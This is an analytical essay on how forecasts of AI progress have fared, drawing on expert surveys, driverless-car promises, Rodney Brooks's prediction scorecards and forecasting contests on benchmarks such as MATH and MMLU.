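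AI Impacts explains that the organisers assigned the wordings at random, so these differences don't come from asking different kinds of researchers. Each person got either years or probabilities throughout. The organisers had also tested the questions on volunteers who thought aloud as they answered, to find out how people interpreted them. They kept the different wordings because earlier surveys had shown how much the answers depended on them.

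The largest difference is between the dates for high-level machine intelligence (every task) and for the full automation of labour (every occupation). The question about occupations comes after a list of questions about particular jobs. The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey was not unusual, as the median dates from three of the surveys show:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
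|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The dates are also in the wrong order. Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better than people could also do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier, but it is always at least half a century later. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio that gives the 2024 figures, reports that the researchers behind the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Thinking about particular jobs may remind people of practical obstacles they overlook when asked about "every task".

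People usually quote only the earlier date. In 2022 the headline figure was 2059, and AI Impacts acknowledged in its announcement, *2022 ai expert survey results*, that leaving out the question about occupations had biased that figure.

Alexander thinks most respondents had no settled view. Many had spent their careers on something like computer vision or robot arms, and had perhaps never tried to estimate when human-level AI would arrive before taking the survey. People in that position make up an answer on the spot, and small changes in wording can change it a lot. Knowing how to build AI systems doesn't necessarily make someone better at this kind of forecast.

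The same survey answers can produce different dates, depending on how analysts combine them. According to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), analysts usually turn each person's three answers into a smooth curve of probability over time, then merge the curves into one. Both steps involve choices, which may be why sources report different results for the 2016 panel. Levermore's and Alexander's tables both give 2046 as the median date for a bestselling novel, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on a separate 2019 survey, puts the 2016 panel's median at 2059.

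### The dates that came due in 2026

When Levermore scored the forecasts, he expected another five years to roughly double the data. Much of that data came sooner because many of the median dates given in 2016 were exactly ten years away. By the summer of 2026, the median dates for 28 of the 32 tasks had passed. The remaining four tasks were the Putnam math competition, proving theorems publishable in top journals, writing a bestseller and translating a newly discovered language.

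If one again draws a straight line through each task's three dates, the researchers' dates imply that about 18 or 19 of the tasks should have been feasible by then. Levermore counted 10 feasible tasks in early 2023, so AI would have had to become able to do eight or nine more in three and a half years to keep pace. If it managed fewer, the 2016 panel was too optimistic overall, even though language models surprised people.

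The tasks forecast for 2026 include assembling any Lego set, running the 5 km race, reading aloud as naturally as a person, writing the two kinds of pop song, and playing a randomly chosen computer game as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of play. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that AI is at least close to doing the last of these, but a randomly chosen game might require fast reactions in a three-dimensional world.

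Mathematics may turn out to be the researchers' biggest error. Their median date for top-journal theorems was 2066, so if GPT-5.6 Sol's reported proof of the cycle double cover conjecture counts, AI did the task forty years early. The 2016 panel also gave the task a 10% chance by 2026, so the result is surprising but doesn't make the forecast unreasonable. There is good reason not to count the proof yet, because Levermore labels the task "Prove and generate top theorems", and people had stated this conjecture long before.

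The Putnam forecasts are harder to judge. AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad makes the 2016 panel's date of 2051 look much too late, but the Olympiad is for school students, and the survey's task is to match the top competitors in a university contest. The 2022 panel did very badly on other tasks, but its date of 2027 for this one looks far more plausible.

A full rescoring could also show which way of asking produces better forecasts. For the top-forty song, one group's answer amounts to a 50% chance by 2026, and the other group's is 27.5%. If AI could do it by then, the squared errors are 0.25 for the first group and 0.53 for the second. If not, they are 0.25 and 0.08. Repeating this for every task that people dated both ways would show whether the more cautious answers, which usually came from asking for a probability, were more accurate.

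### Later surveys

Researchers have kept bringing some dates forward. The median date for AI writing a bestselling novel moved from 2034 in the 2019 survey to 2032 in the 2022 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* suggests that the 2019 respondents were reacting to advances in language processing from the transformer, the design behind modern language models. But they were also more optimistic than the 2016 panel about Lego and top-forty songs, which have much less to do with language.

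For the October 2023 AI Impacts survey, the organisers expanded their invitations from two publication venues to six. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers. The list of tasks grew to 39 and included building a website that processes payments, according to *Katja Grace*, Time's profile of the survey's lead researcher. Most questions stayed the same, so the answers can be compared with those from 2016 and 2022.

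The most recent results, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, come from a survey in December 2024. Portfolio reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies and excluded people they had invited by mistake. They published the results in September 2026, more than 18 months after the survey. Anyone scoring the forecasts needs to count from the survey date, because some tasks that respondents expected soon may have been done before publication.

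The organisers think that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. These researchers are the best placed to date the tasks, because the survey's definition of "feasible" depends on what a top laboratory could do. Researchers elsewhere can see what the companies release, but they have to guess what the companies could build next.

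## Which tasks have taken longer than predicted, and why?

The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 were too hopeful about laundry, StarCraft and Angry Birds. Late arrivals like these suggest that the tasks are harder than experts thought. But a task can also be late because nobody worked on it, or seem late because one enthusiast gave an early date. Four checks help to separate these cases:

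1. Did somebody predict a date, in words clear enough to check?
2. Who was it, and did other people in the field agree?
3. Has anyone made a serious attempt at the task?
4. Is AI still unable to do the task, or is it able but not widely used?

### Angry Birds

Angry Birds is a mobile game in which the player knocks down towers of blocks by firing birds from a catapult. The 2016 panel expected AI to beat the best players by 2020, and the 2022 panel moved the date to 2024. Both dates came from surveys of researchers, so the forecast passes the first two checks.

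Angry Birds has had much less research effort than Go. University teams have entered an annual Angry Birds competition since 2012, but the leading laboratories have largely ignored it, while DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo.

Angry Birds isn't trivial, because a small change in the angle of a shot can make a tower fall quite differently, and the player has only a few birds for each level. But a program could practise as often as its makers liked, and DeepMind's methods work best under those conditions. The survey counts a task as "feasible" if a top laboratory could get AI to do it within a year. By that definition, AI may have been ready to master Angry Birds years ago, so the missed dates are poor evidence that experts underestimated the game.

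### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Hinton's prediction about radiology had dates, 2021 and 2026, but it was one man's opinion, and he wasn't a radiologist. Developers have put plenty of effort into the field since, and by 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology.

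The fourth check matters most here. AI has become good at finding particular diseases in images. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, AI marked suspicious areas and decided whether each scan needed one or two radiologists. Doctors using it found 29% more cancers than pairs of doctors without it, and had 44% less reading to do. But the system still relied on radiologists, and a program that finds one disease covers only a small part of what a scan might show. Radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for their reports.

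Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was worse than his forecast about image analysis. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

### Driverless cars

Companies made many dated promises about driverless cars:

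| Company and date of promise | Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016 | Mass-produced robotaxis with no steering wheel | 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| Tesla, 2016 | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Tesla missed the deadline |
| General Motors, 2017 | Robotaxi service in large cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began paid driverless rides in 2022, and GM closed the service in 2024 |
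| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million rides a day | About 2022 | About 1,500 Jaguars by May 2025 |
| Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla's first service without safety staff in the car began in 2026 |

These companies were raising money or selling cars, so their promises don't show what most engineers expected. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had collected twenty predictions that executives made up to 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he reports that eighteen had come due and none of those had come true, even late. The same excitement influenced all the executives, so this is weaker evidence than eighteen independent misses. Brooks also doesn't count a car as driverless if it needs help from remote staff, and a more lenient judge might count some of the promises as late rather than failed.

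Lack of effort can't explain the delay in self-driving cars. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, and Google's sister company Waymo raised $5.6 billion for its 2025 expansion alone.

By late 2026 robotaxis were an ordinary service in parts of the United States. Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. That is still only about a fourteenth of the million rides a day that Waymo described in 2018. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

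Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries per mile than human drivers in the same areas, according to the company's own figures, reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Over 271.3 million miles in five cities, up to June 2026, Waymo's rate was 0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

Even so, Waymo's cars cannot yet handle everything a human driver can. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways because they kept driving into active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the cars did so again in November, after Waymo had tried to correct the problem in the spring. Another car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Earlier in the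 year Waymo had paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

Waymo said that the latest construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries, so they don't appear in the crash figures. A low injury rate therefore doesn't prove that the cars can handle every situation. After the California DMV barred it from freeways, Waymo stopped using them in its other markets too but continued on ordinary streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

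Driverless cars therefore fail the fourth check in both ways. They lack some of the ability, and their use has spread slowly, reaching 15 cities by November 2026.

Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023) suggests that such delays occur because engineers discover the full difficulty of some problems only as they solve parts of them. They can't learn how a self-driving car reacts to windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane, and it won't cover enough miles to meet many fire crews until it can deal with rubbish. Engineers knew from the start that driving involved unusual situations, but few expected pranksters to disable cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. The floods and construction zones of 2026 fit this explanation well.

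Second Thoughts concludes that estimates based on current abilities will always tend to be too optimistic. This conclusion is too strong, because engineers can also find that a problem is easier than they thought, as early chess programmers did when search turned out to be enough.

### Why reliability takes so long

A self-driving car can perform well in a demonstration long before it is safe enough to sell. Suppose it injures someone once every 10,000 miles. It would have a 99.9% chance of completing a ten-mile demonstration without injuring anyone, but it would be more than 26 times as dangerous as the human drivers in Waymo's comparison.

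Proving that a car is safe also takes a lot of driving. If crashes happen at a constant average rate, a company's cars must drive about 800,000 miles without an injury for it to be 95% confident that they injure people less often than those drivers. The United States has a little over one death per 100 million miles, so the same test for deaths takes roughly 250 million miles without one. Waymo's total mileage passed that distance only in 2026.

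Tasks with many steps have a similar problem. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing 100 independent steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. The table shows how quickly this chance falls as jobs get longer:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
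| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To do a job ten times as long with the same chance of success, a system must make about a tenth as many mistakes per step. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a test score, but it can make a system that only worked as a demonstration reliable enough to be a product.

The calculation assumes that the chance of success at each step stays at 99% however the earlier steps went. This assumption can fail in several ways:

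- Mistakes may share a cause. If 1% of jobs contain something that defeats the system at every step, and the other 99% go perfectly, the average success per step is still 99%, but the system completes 99% of its jobs.
- The system may correct itself. If it repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do any harm, it completes about 90% of jobs with 100 steps.
- Small faults may build up. A robot that puts a shirt down slightly crooked may then face a position it has never practised. If its success rate falls to 98% for the last 50 steps, it completes only 22% of its jobs.

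Problems can also be much worse when one cause affects a whole fleet. Waymo's cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm what to do when traffic lights are dark. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the staff couldn't keep up with the requests. Brooks describes stationary cars blocking junctions across the city. There had been enough staff for isolated problems and smaller power cuts, but not for hundreds of cars needing help at once.

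### Laundry and household robots

The 2016 panel expected robots to fold laundry by mid-2021, and the 2022 panel expected it by 2027. AI Impacts required the robot to fold as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee, so a slow demonstration doesn't count.

In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, took about 25 minutes to fold a towel. In 2019 a Japanese company that was developing a clothes-folding wardrobe called the Laundroid went bankrupt. By 2022 a system developed at Berkeley could fold 30 to 40 garments an hour. More recently the American companies Figure and Physical Intelligence have shown robots folding laundry with skills learned from examples, but they have yet to show that these robots match a shop worker's speed across a full day of varied clothes.

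Getting around a home is also difficult for robots. In 2018 Brooks predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would have a robot that could handle the steps, clutter and narrow gaps of almost any American home. By summer 2026 he had not seen one. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks writes that the "homes" in company videos are film sets with wide, clear paths and no people.

That description is too sweeping. In tests in 2025, Physical Intelligence's robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms in real homes that were not in their training data. But they moved on wheels and couldn't climb steps, so they didn't meet his standard either.

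Brooks is even more doubtful about humanoid robots. In his January scorecard he says that people remotely control the robots in every live demonstration of handling objects, that batteries last minutes instead of hours, and that a robot that falls needs a person to pick it up. One chief executive has nevertheless predicted humanoids in 10% of American homes by 2030. Brooks has a commercial interest in the argument, because his current company sells a different kind of robot, but he also quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article in which several makers of humanoids say much the same. The chief technology officer of Agility Robotics said his company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid that did useful work.

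### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in the 1980s that computers could match adults on intelligence tests and at draughts but couldn't see or move as well as a one-year-old. The observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for computers, and vice versa, is now called Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was that animals have been evolving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these abilities are highly refined, and people use them without noticing how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he argued that it only seems especially difficult because people haven't yet become good at it.

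This isn't a law, because engineers have reproduced some older abilities before newer ones. Sight is far older than language, yet programs were matching people on a standard test of image recognition by about 2015, years before any could hold a fluent conversation. Animals were also running long before any had hands like ours, but several humanoid robots finished a half-marathon in Beijing in 2025, while robot hands remain clumsy.

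The paradox may partly reflect which tasks people choose to study and talk about. Adding two small numbers is easy for both people and computers, and predicting share prices ten years ahead is hard for both, so neither seems surprising. Chess and walking attract attention because people and computers differ so much on them. Anyone who looks only at such cases will conclude that tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa, even if the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated overall.

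A fair test of the paradox would use a list of tasks written before anyone knew the results. The 2016 survey comes fairly close, although its organisers didn't choose the tasks at random. The unexpectedly fast progress in writing and coding fits the paradox, but the slow progress at games such as StarCraft fits it much less well.

A shortage of data may explain more of the delay in robotics than evolution does. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had already written, but nobody has a comparable record of what fingers feel while buttoning a shirt. Robots must collect much of this data in real time, and they break things in the process. If this is the main obstacle, household robots could improve quickly once companies have enough robots gathering data.

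Brooks disagrees, arguing that companies are collecting the wrong data and teaching robots the wrong thing because their methods ignore or try to remove the forces involved in handling objects. He thinks robots will also need new materials and mechanical designs to look after elderly people safely.

Results from 2025 and 2026 narrow the paradox without settling this argument. Robots can now run, dance and do somersaults on surfaces they have practised for. Suction grippers have become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles, while jointed hands have improved slowly. The remaining difficulty is mostly with touch and unfamiliar places, no longer with movement in general.

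### Brooks's record

Brooks has the best-documented record of sceptical predictions because he published them with dates and reviews them every year. On 1 January 2018 he made a long list of predictions about cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He marked most items "no earlier than" a certain year, some "by" a certain year, and others "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. He released his latest review in summer 2026.

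His doubts about robots have held up well. He predicted that no robot would carry parcels from a van into a house, or help elderly people with several physical tasks, before 2028. Neither was close in 2026. He already counts both predictions as correct and thinks even his own dates were too optimistic.

The words "no earlier than" make this record look better than it is. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date, so someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every item would almost never be wrong. Brooks deserves credit mainly where other people promised earlier dates, as they did with driverless cars.

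He has sometimes expected progress to be slower than it was. In 2018 he said that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would reach a major American city no earlier than 2032. He now accepts that Waymo has a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", and by his count it arrived eight years earlier than he predicted. He doesn't call his prediction a miss, because staff can give the cars instructions remotely and the cars don't always stop where he asks.

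That is a defensible reading of "driverless", but Brooks doesn't apply it consistently. He also predicted that such services wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. In his summer review he agreed to count cars with remote help for that prediction, which makes it harder for him to be right. If he did the same for the 2032 prediction, it would probably be wrong.

Brooks declared the 50-city prediction correct eighteen months early. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026, and couldn't see how it would then grow fivefold in 2027. But Waymo was operating in 15 cities by November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Having tripled in a year, it would need to slightly more than triple again to reach 50. Brooks will probably still be right, given Waymo's trouble on freeways, but his argument is weaker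 than it was in the summer.

Brooks also underestimated how soon Tesla's robotaxis would carry passengers. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real robotaxi service, and that a model without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment. That month Tesla removed the safety staff from its robotaxis in Austin, as UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio* reports. By November the public could ride in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin and Dallas, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*. Brooks may yet be right about the business, as the service is still small, with more than 400 registered robotaxis in Austin but only 24 in Fort Worth and five in Miami.

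One of his successes is also debatable. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as that thing. But he also explains that they use the same kind of neural network as earlier deep learning, with more layers. He was right that something big would happen, but it wasn't really a replacement for deep learning.

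### Executives' deadlines for software

Software companies have missed deadlines too. The LessWrong user jessicata, who grades public predictions about AI every year, found that most of those about 2025 overestimated progress. Forecasters in a separate survey also overestimated that year's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

Whether an executive was wrong often depends on the exact words:

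| Speaker and claim | Due | Verdict on the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic: "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | False on any useful reading |
| Elon Musk: AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Mostly false, but he left room for doubt |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta: AI writes most of the code for its coding-agent projects | About October 2026 | Needs Meta's own figures |
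| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft: AI can act over "infinitely long time horizons" | End of 2026 | Impossible to confirm literally |

Amodei didn't say which code he meant when he predicted that AI would write 90% of it. If he meant every line written anywhere, the claim is almost meaningless, because a simple script can print millions of lines. Jessicata preferred to count code that large technology companies had accepted into their products, and thought that AI's share was below 90% at the deadline. A commenter thought Amodei might have meant economically useful code, since he was talking about jobs, but also concluded that he was probably wrong. Even if AI had written 90% of the code, programmers could still have decided what to build and checked the results.

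Musk was more certain in his later prediction than in his earlier one, which he had qualified with "probably". In 2025 he said that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year, and that otherwise it would come "next year for sure".

In 2025, Anthropic said it expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, and that these systems would work on their own for hours, days or even weeks. As one commenter pointed out, this isn't a prediction of Nobel-level discoveries, which usually take years. A lack of such discoveries by early 2027 wouldn't prove Anthropic wrong.

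Jessicata warns that people who publish striking near-term predictions tend to expect dramatic progress, so a list of their claims will be more optimistic than the field as a whole. The same list includes a prediction of jessicata's own that underestimated progress. In 2023 jessicata thought that by 2025 language models might solve one word puzzle, which asks for a 20-word sequence with a set pattern of repeated words, but would probably still fail at a similar puzzle that people find easy. The models improved faster than that, and jessicata marked the prediction false.

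## Why did language models beat the forecasts made in 2021 and 2022?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks over the next four years. Less than a year later, the best score on one benchmark was about four times the forecast. Other forecasters also underestimated language models in 2022, though many of them knew about that result.

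### MATH and MMLU

Two of Steinhardt's benchmarks tested language models. MATH contains problems from American contests for strong high-school students, and the solver has to produce an answer instead of choosing one from a list. One such problem might be to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5. The solver can avoid calculating 7¹⁰⁰ by noticing that the remainders of 7, 7², 7³ and so on repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 3, 1. Since 100 is a multiple of 4, the answer is 1.

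Computer-science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on the MATH benchmark, while the best model in 2021 scored 6.9%. The blog Planned Obsolescence quotes the benchmark's creators, who found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger. They thought substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as bigger models.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. A medical question might describe a patient with bleeding gums and slow-healing wounds, and ask which of four vitamins she lacks. Random guessing scores about 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, and a specialist would score about 90% in her own field.

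### Steinhardt's contest

The forecasters came from Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 of them took part, for prizes of $5,000 per benchmark. They gave probabilities for the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. These were their central forecasts for the first deadline:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score | Difference in points |
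|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Recognising pictures altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The scores on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. The forecasters had considered even a score of 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. They had forecast 52% for June 2025, a level AI nearly reached three years early.

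The size of the MATH error depended on a coincidence. Google announced the 50.3% score, by a model called Minerva, on the day of the deadline. The best score until then had been about 7%, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been slightly too high. It would still have been clear by the next deadline that the forecasters had underestimated progress.

The forecasters may not have tried hard enough, because the average payout was only about $20 per question. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty they could express. Steinhardt had a partial check on these problems, because he had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. Samotsvety used software without this limit and still gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3%.

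Another forecaster, Eli Lifland, later estimated a 40% chance that his range would have included the MMLU result with better software. He thought it would very probably still have excluded the MATH result.

Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the forecasters, and their prediction of 52% on MATH by 2025 seemed "wild" to him when he first saw it. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have been even more cautious, and someone had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. However, hardly any researchers had written down a forecast he could check.

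### The second year

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. He had given a 41% chance that the MATH score would be lower than it was and a 66% chance that the MMLU score would be, so both results were close to the middle of his range. The combined forecast on Metaculus was slightly better than his.

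He forecast MATH scores partly by extending the recent trend. Scores had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, which would have taken them to 85% by the deadline. He guessed that progress would continue at 60% of that rate, which gave 71%. He also listed possible improvements to the models and estimated how many points each might add.

The Hypermind forecasts for MMLU were again much too low. In July 2022 the median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had worked out that combining the strengths of two existing models would give about 74%.

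Sarma and colleagues oversimplify the experts' record when they cite the contest as evidence that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. In the first year, Steinhardt knew the experts' views only from informal conversations. In the second year, he looked at written forecasts from another tournament and thought the experts had done fairly well, though they were probably too confident. He suggested that people forecast better when they have to give numbers and have some incentive to be right.

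Two good forecasts are also weak evidence of forecasting skill, and the accuracy of the MATH forecast depended on the contest's rules. The paper that reported the winning score described another version of the model that scored about ten points higher, but the contest excluded it because its developers had trained it on prohibited data. If that version had counted, Steinhardt's forecast would have been too low instead of slightly too high.

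Later scores suggest that forecasters had still not adjusted enough. In July 2022, the Metaculus median forecast for the MATH score in June 2025 was 88%. The best score had already reached 94.8% by the start of 2025, according to the resolution of the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021).

### The Persuasion Tournament

The other large set of forecasts from this period comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. They made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and then revised their answers. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had come due.

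Four of these concerned tests of AI. QuALITY, the only one not yet described, asks multiple-choice questions about long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
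| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but this is much weaker evidence than four independent wins would be. If the results were independent, the probability of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. A reader who had trusted the two groups equally should then favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

However, all four results depended on better language models, so they aren't independent. If they had to happen together or not at all, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the Olympiad gold alone, and the odds in favour of the experts would be only 3.7 to 1. The right figure lies between this and the figure that assumes independence, probably nearer 3.7 to 1.

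Some of the superforecasters' early answers were out of date. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva had reached 50% at about the time they were answering, and Steinhardt concluded that they hadn't taken it into account. They raised their forecasts considerably in the final stage. By then, one participant had read Steinhardt's first results and took them "as a warning to not underestimate future progress".

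### Were the forecasters pessimistic about all technology?

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) suggests that forecasters may have adapted to a long period of slow technological change, much as startups adapted to low interest rates. A forecaster who has done well for years by predicting little change might do the same for AI.

The tournament's climate questions count against this as a full explanation, because both groups expected too much of green technology:

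| Result for 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters' figure for carbon capture was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. In both AI and climate, the experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about their own field's technology. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate, so their better results on AI don't prove that experts are better forecasters in general. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions that had been resolved.

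Individual members of both groups failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extrapolating the trend. Taking the median of many people's answers improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

### Olympiad gold

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have to write full proofs for six problems over two days. The Olympiad is much harder than MATH, where an answer is enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, both AI safety researchers, had a well-known disagreement about it before the tournament.

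In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about whether AI would advance fairly smoothly, as Christiano expected, or in sudden jumps like the one Yudkowsky saw in AlphaGo. They chose a near-term question on which their views led to different predictions: whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this a probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

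AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result is modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, though both men had thought gold unlikely. Christiano's figure was close to that of the tournament's AI experts.

The medal is also poor evidence about whether AI progress comes in jumps. Years of steady improvement could also lead to a gold medal, and someone who believed in smooth progress could have predicted it by assuming a faster rate. None of the 2025 models solved the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), several AI systems got full marks the following year.

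### The Metaculus AI tournament

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament with a larger set of questions about AI progress, 111 in all, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that forecasters had no overall tendency to expect too much or too little progress.

The forecasters' errors in different categories balanced out. They underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of new papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies, though that could be chance. Many of the overestimates were large.

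Prieto doubts that all these questions measured AI progress well. One group was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations instead of training AI. The number of papers published in six months can depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so we can learn little from the tournament about what has happened since.

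The tournament's forecasts were not very accurate. About 30% of them were no better than spreading the probability evenly over all the allowed answers. But the forecasters didn't underestimate everything to do with AI, which suggests that we need to explain specifically why their benchmark forecasts were too low.

### Did they ignore the trends?

For some benchmarks, forecasters could have done better by looking at past scores. The Metaculus tournament asked forecasters to predict the best score in January 2022 on COCO, a test of finding objects in pictures. The median forecast was 58.9 and the result was 63.3. Prieto saw no obvious jump in scores over that period, so he could not explain why the forecasts were so low. On another benchmark, he thought forecasters had stayed too close to the current record because no new result had appeared for a while, even though the trend over several years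 suggested a higher score.

MMLU is a similar case. DeepMind's Gopher model scored 60.0% in December 2021, so the Hypermind forecast for June 2022 was already too low.

This explanation doesn't fit MATH well. In August 2021 forecasters had almost no trend to extend, because few models had been tested on it and all had scored poorly. Larger models scored only slightly better, so a careful extrapolation would probably have given a number even lower than 12.7%.

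Forecasters could have used the history of other new benchmarks, where the first large gain sometimes comes very quickly. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within about a year. That history was a reason to give 50% on MATH in 2022 more than a tiny probability, though it didn't make that score the obvious prediction.

### Step-by-step reasoning

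Minerva's success came largely from new methods. Google took an existing language model, trained it further on a large amount of mathematical text and had it write out its working before giving an answer.

Writing out the working helps because a language model produces its answer one piece at a time, with limited computation for each piece. A model asked to give only the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5 has to calculate the answer, 1, in a single step. If it first writes the remainders for 7, 7², 7³ and 7⁴, which are 2, 4, 3 and 1, it can use the repeating cycle to work out the answer in the next line.

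Minerva also attempted each problem many times and chose the most common answer. Suppose a model gets the right answer in 40% of its attempts, and no particular wrong answer comes up in more than 10%. Any single attempt will probably be wrong, but over a hundred attempts the right answer will almost always be the most common.

These methods were partly foreseeable. The paper that introduced MATH had said that progress would need better algorithms, and the contest's rules allowed models to write out their working. But forecasters had to judge how soon somebody would find the right methods and how much they would help, which is much harder than extrapolating a trend.

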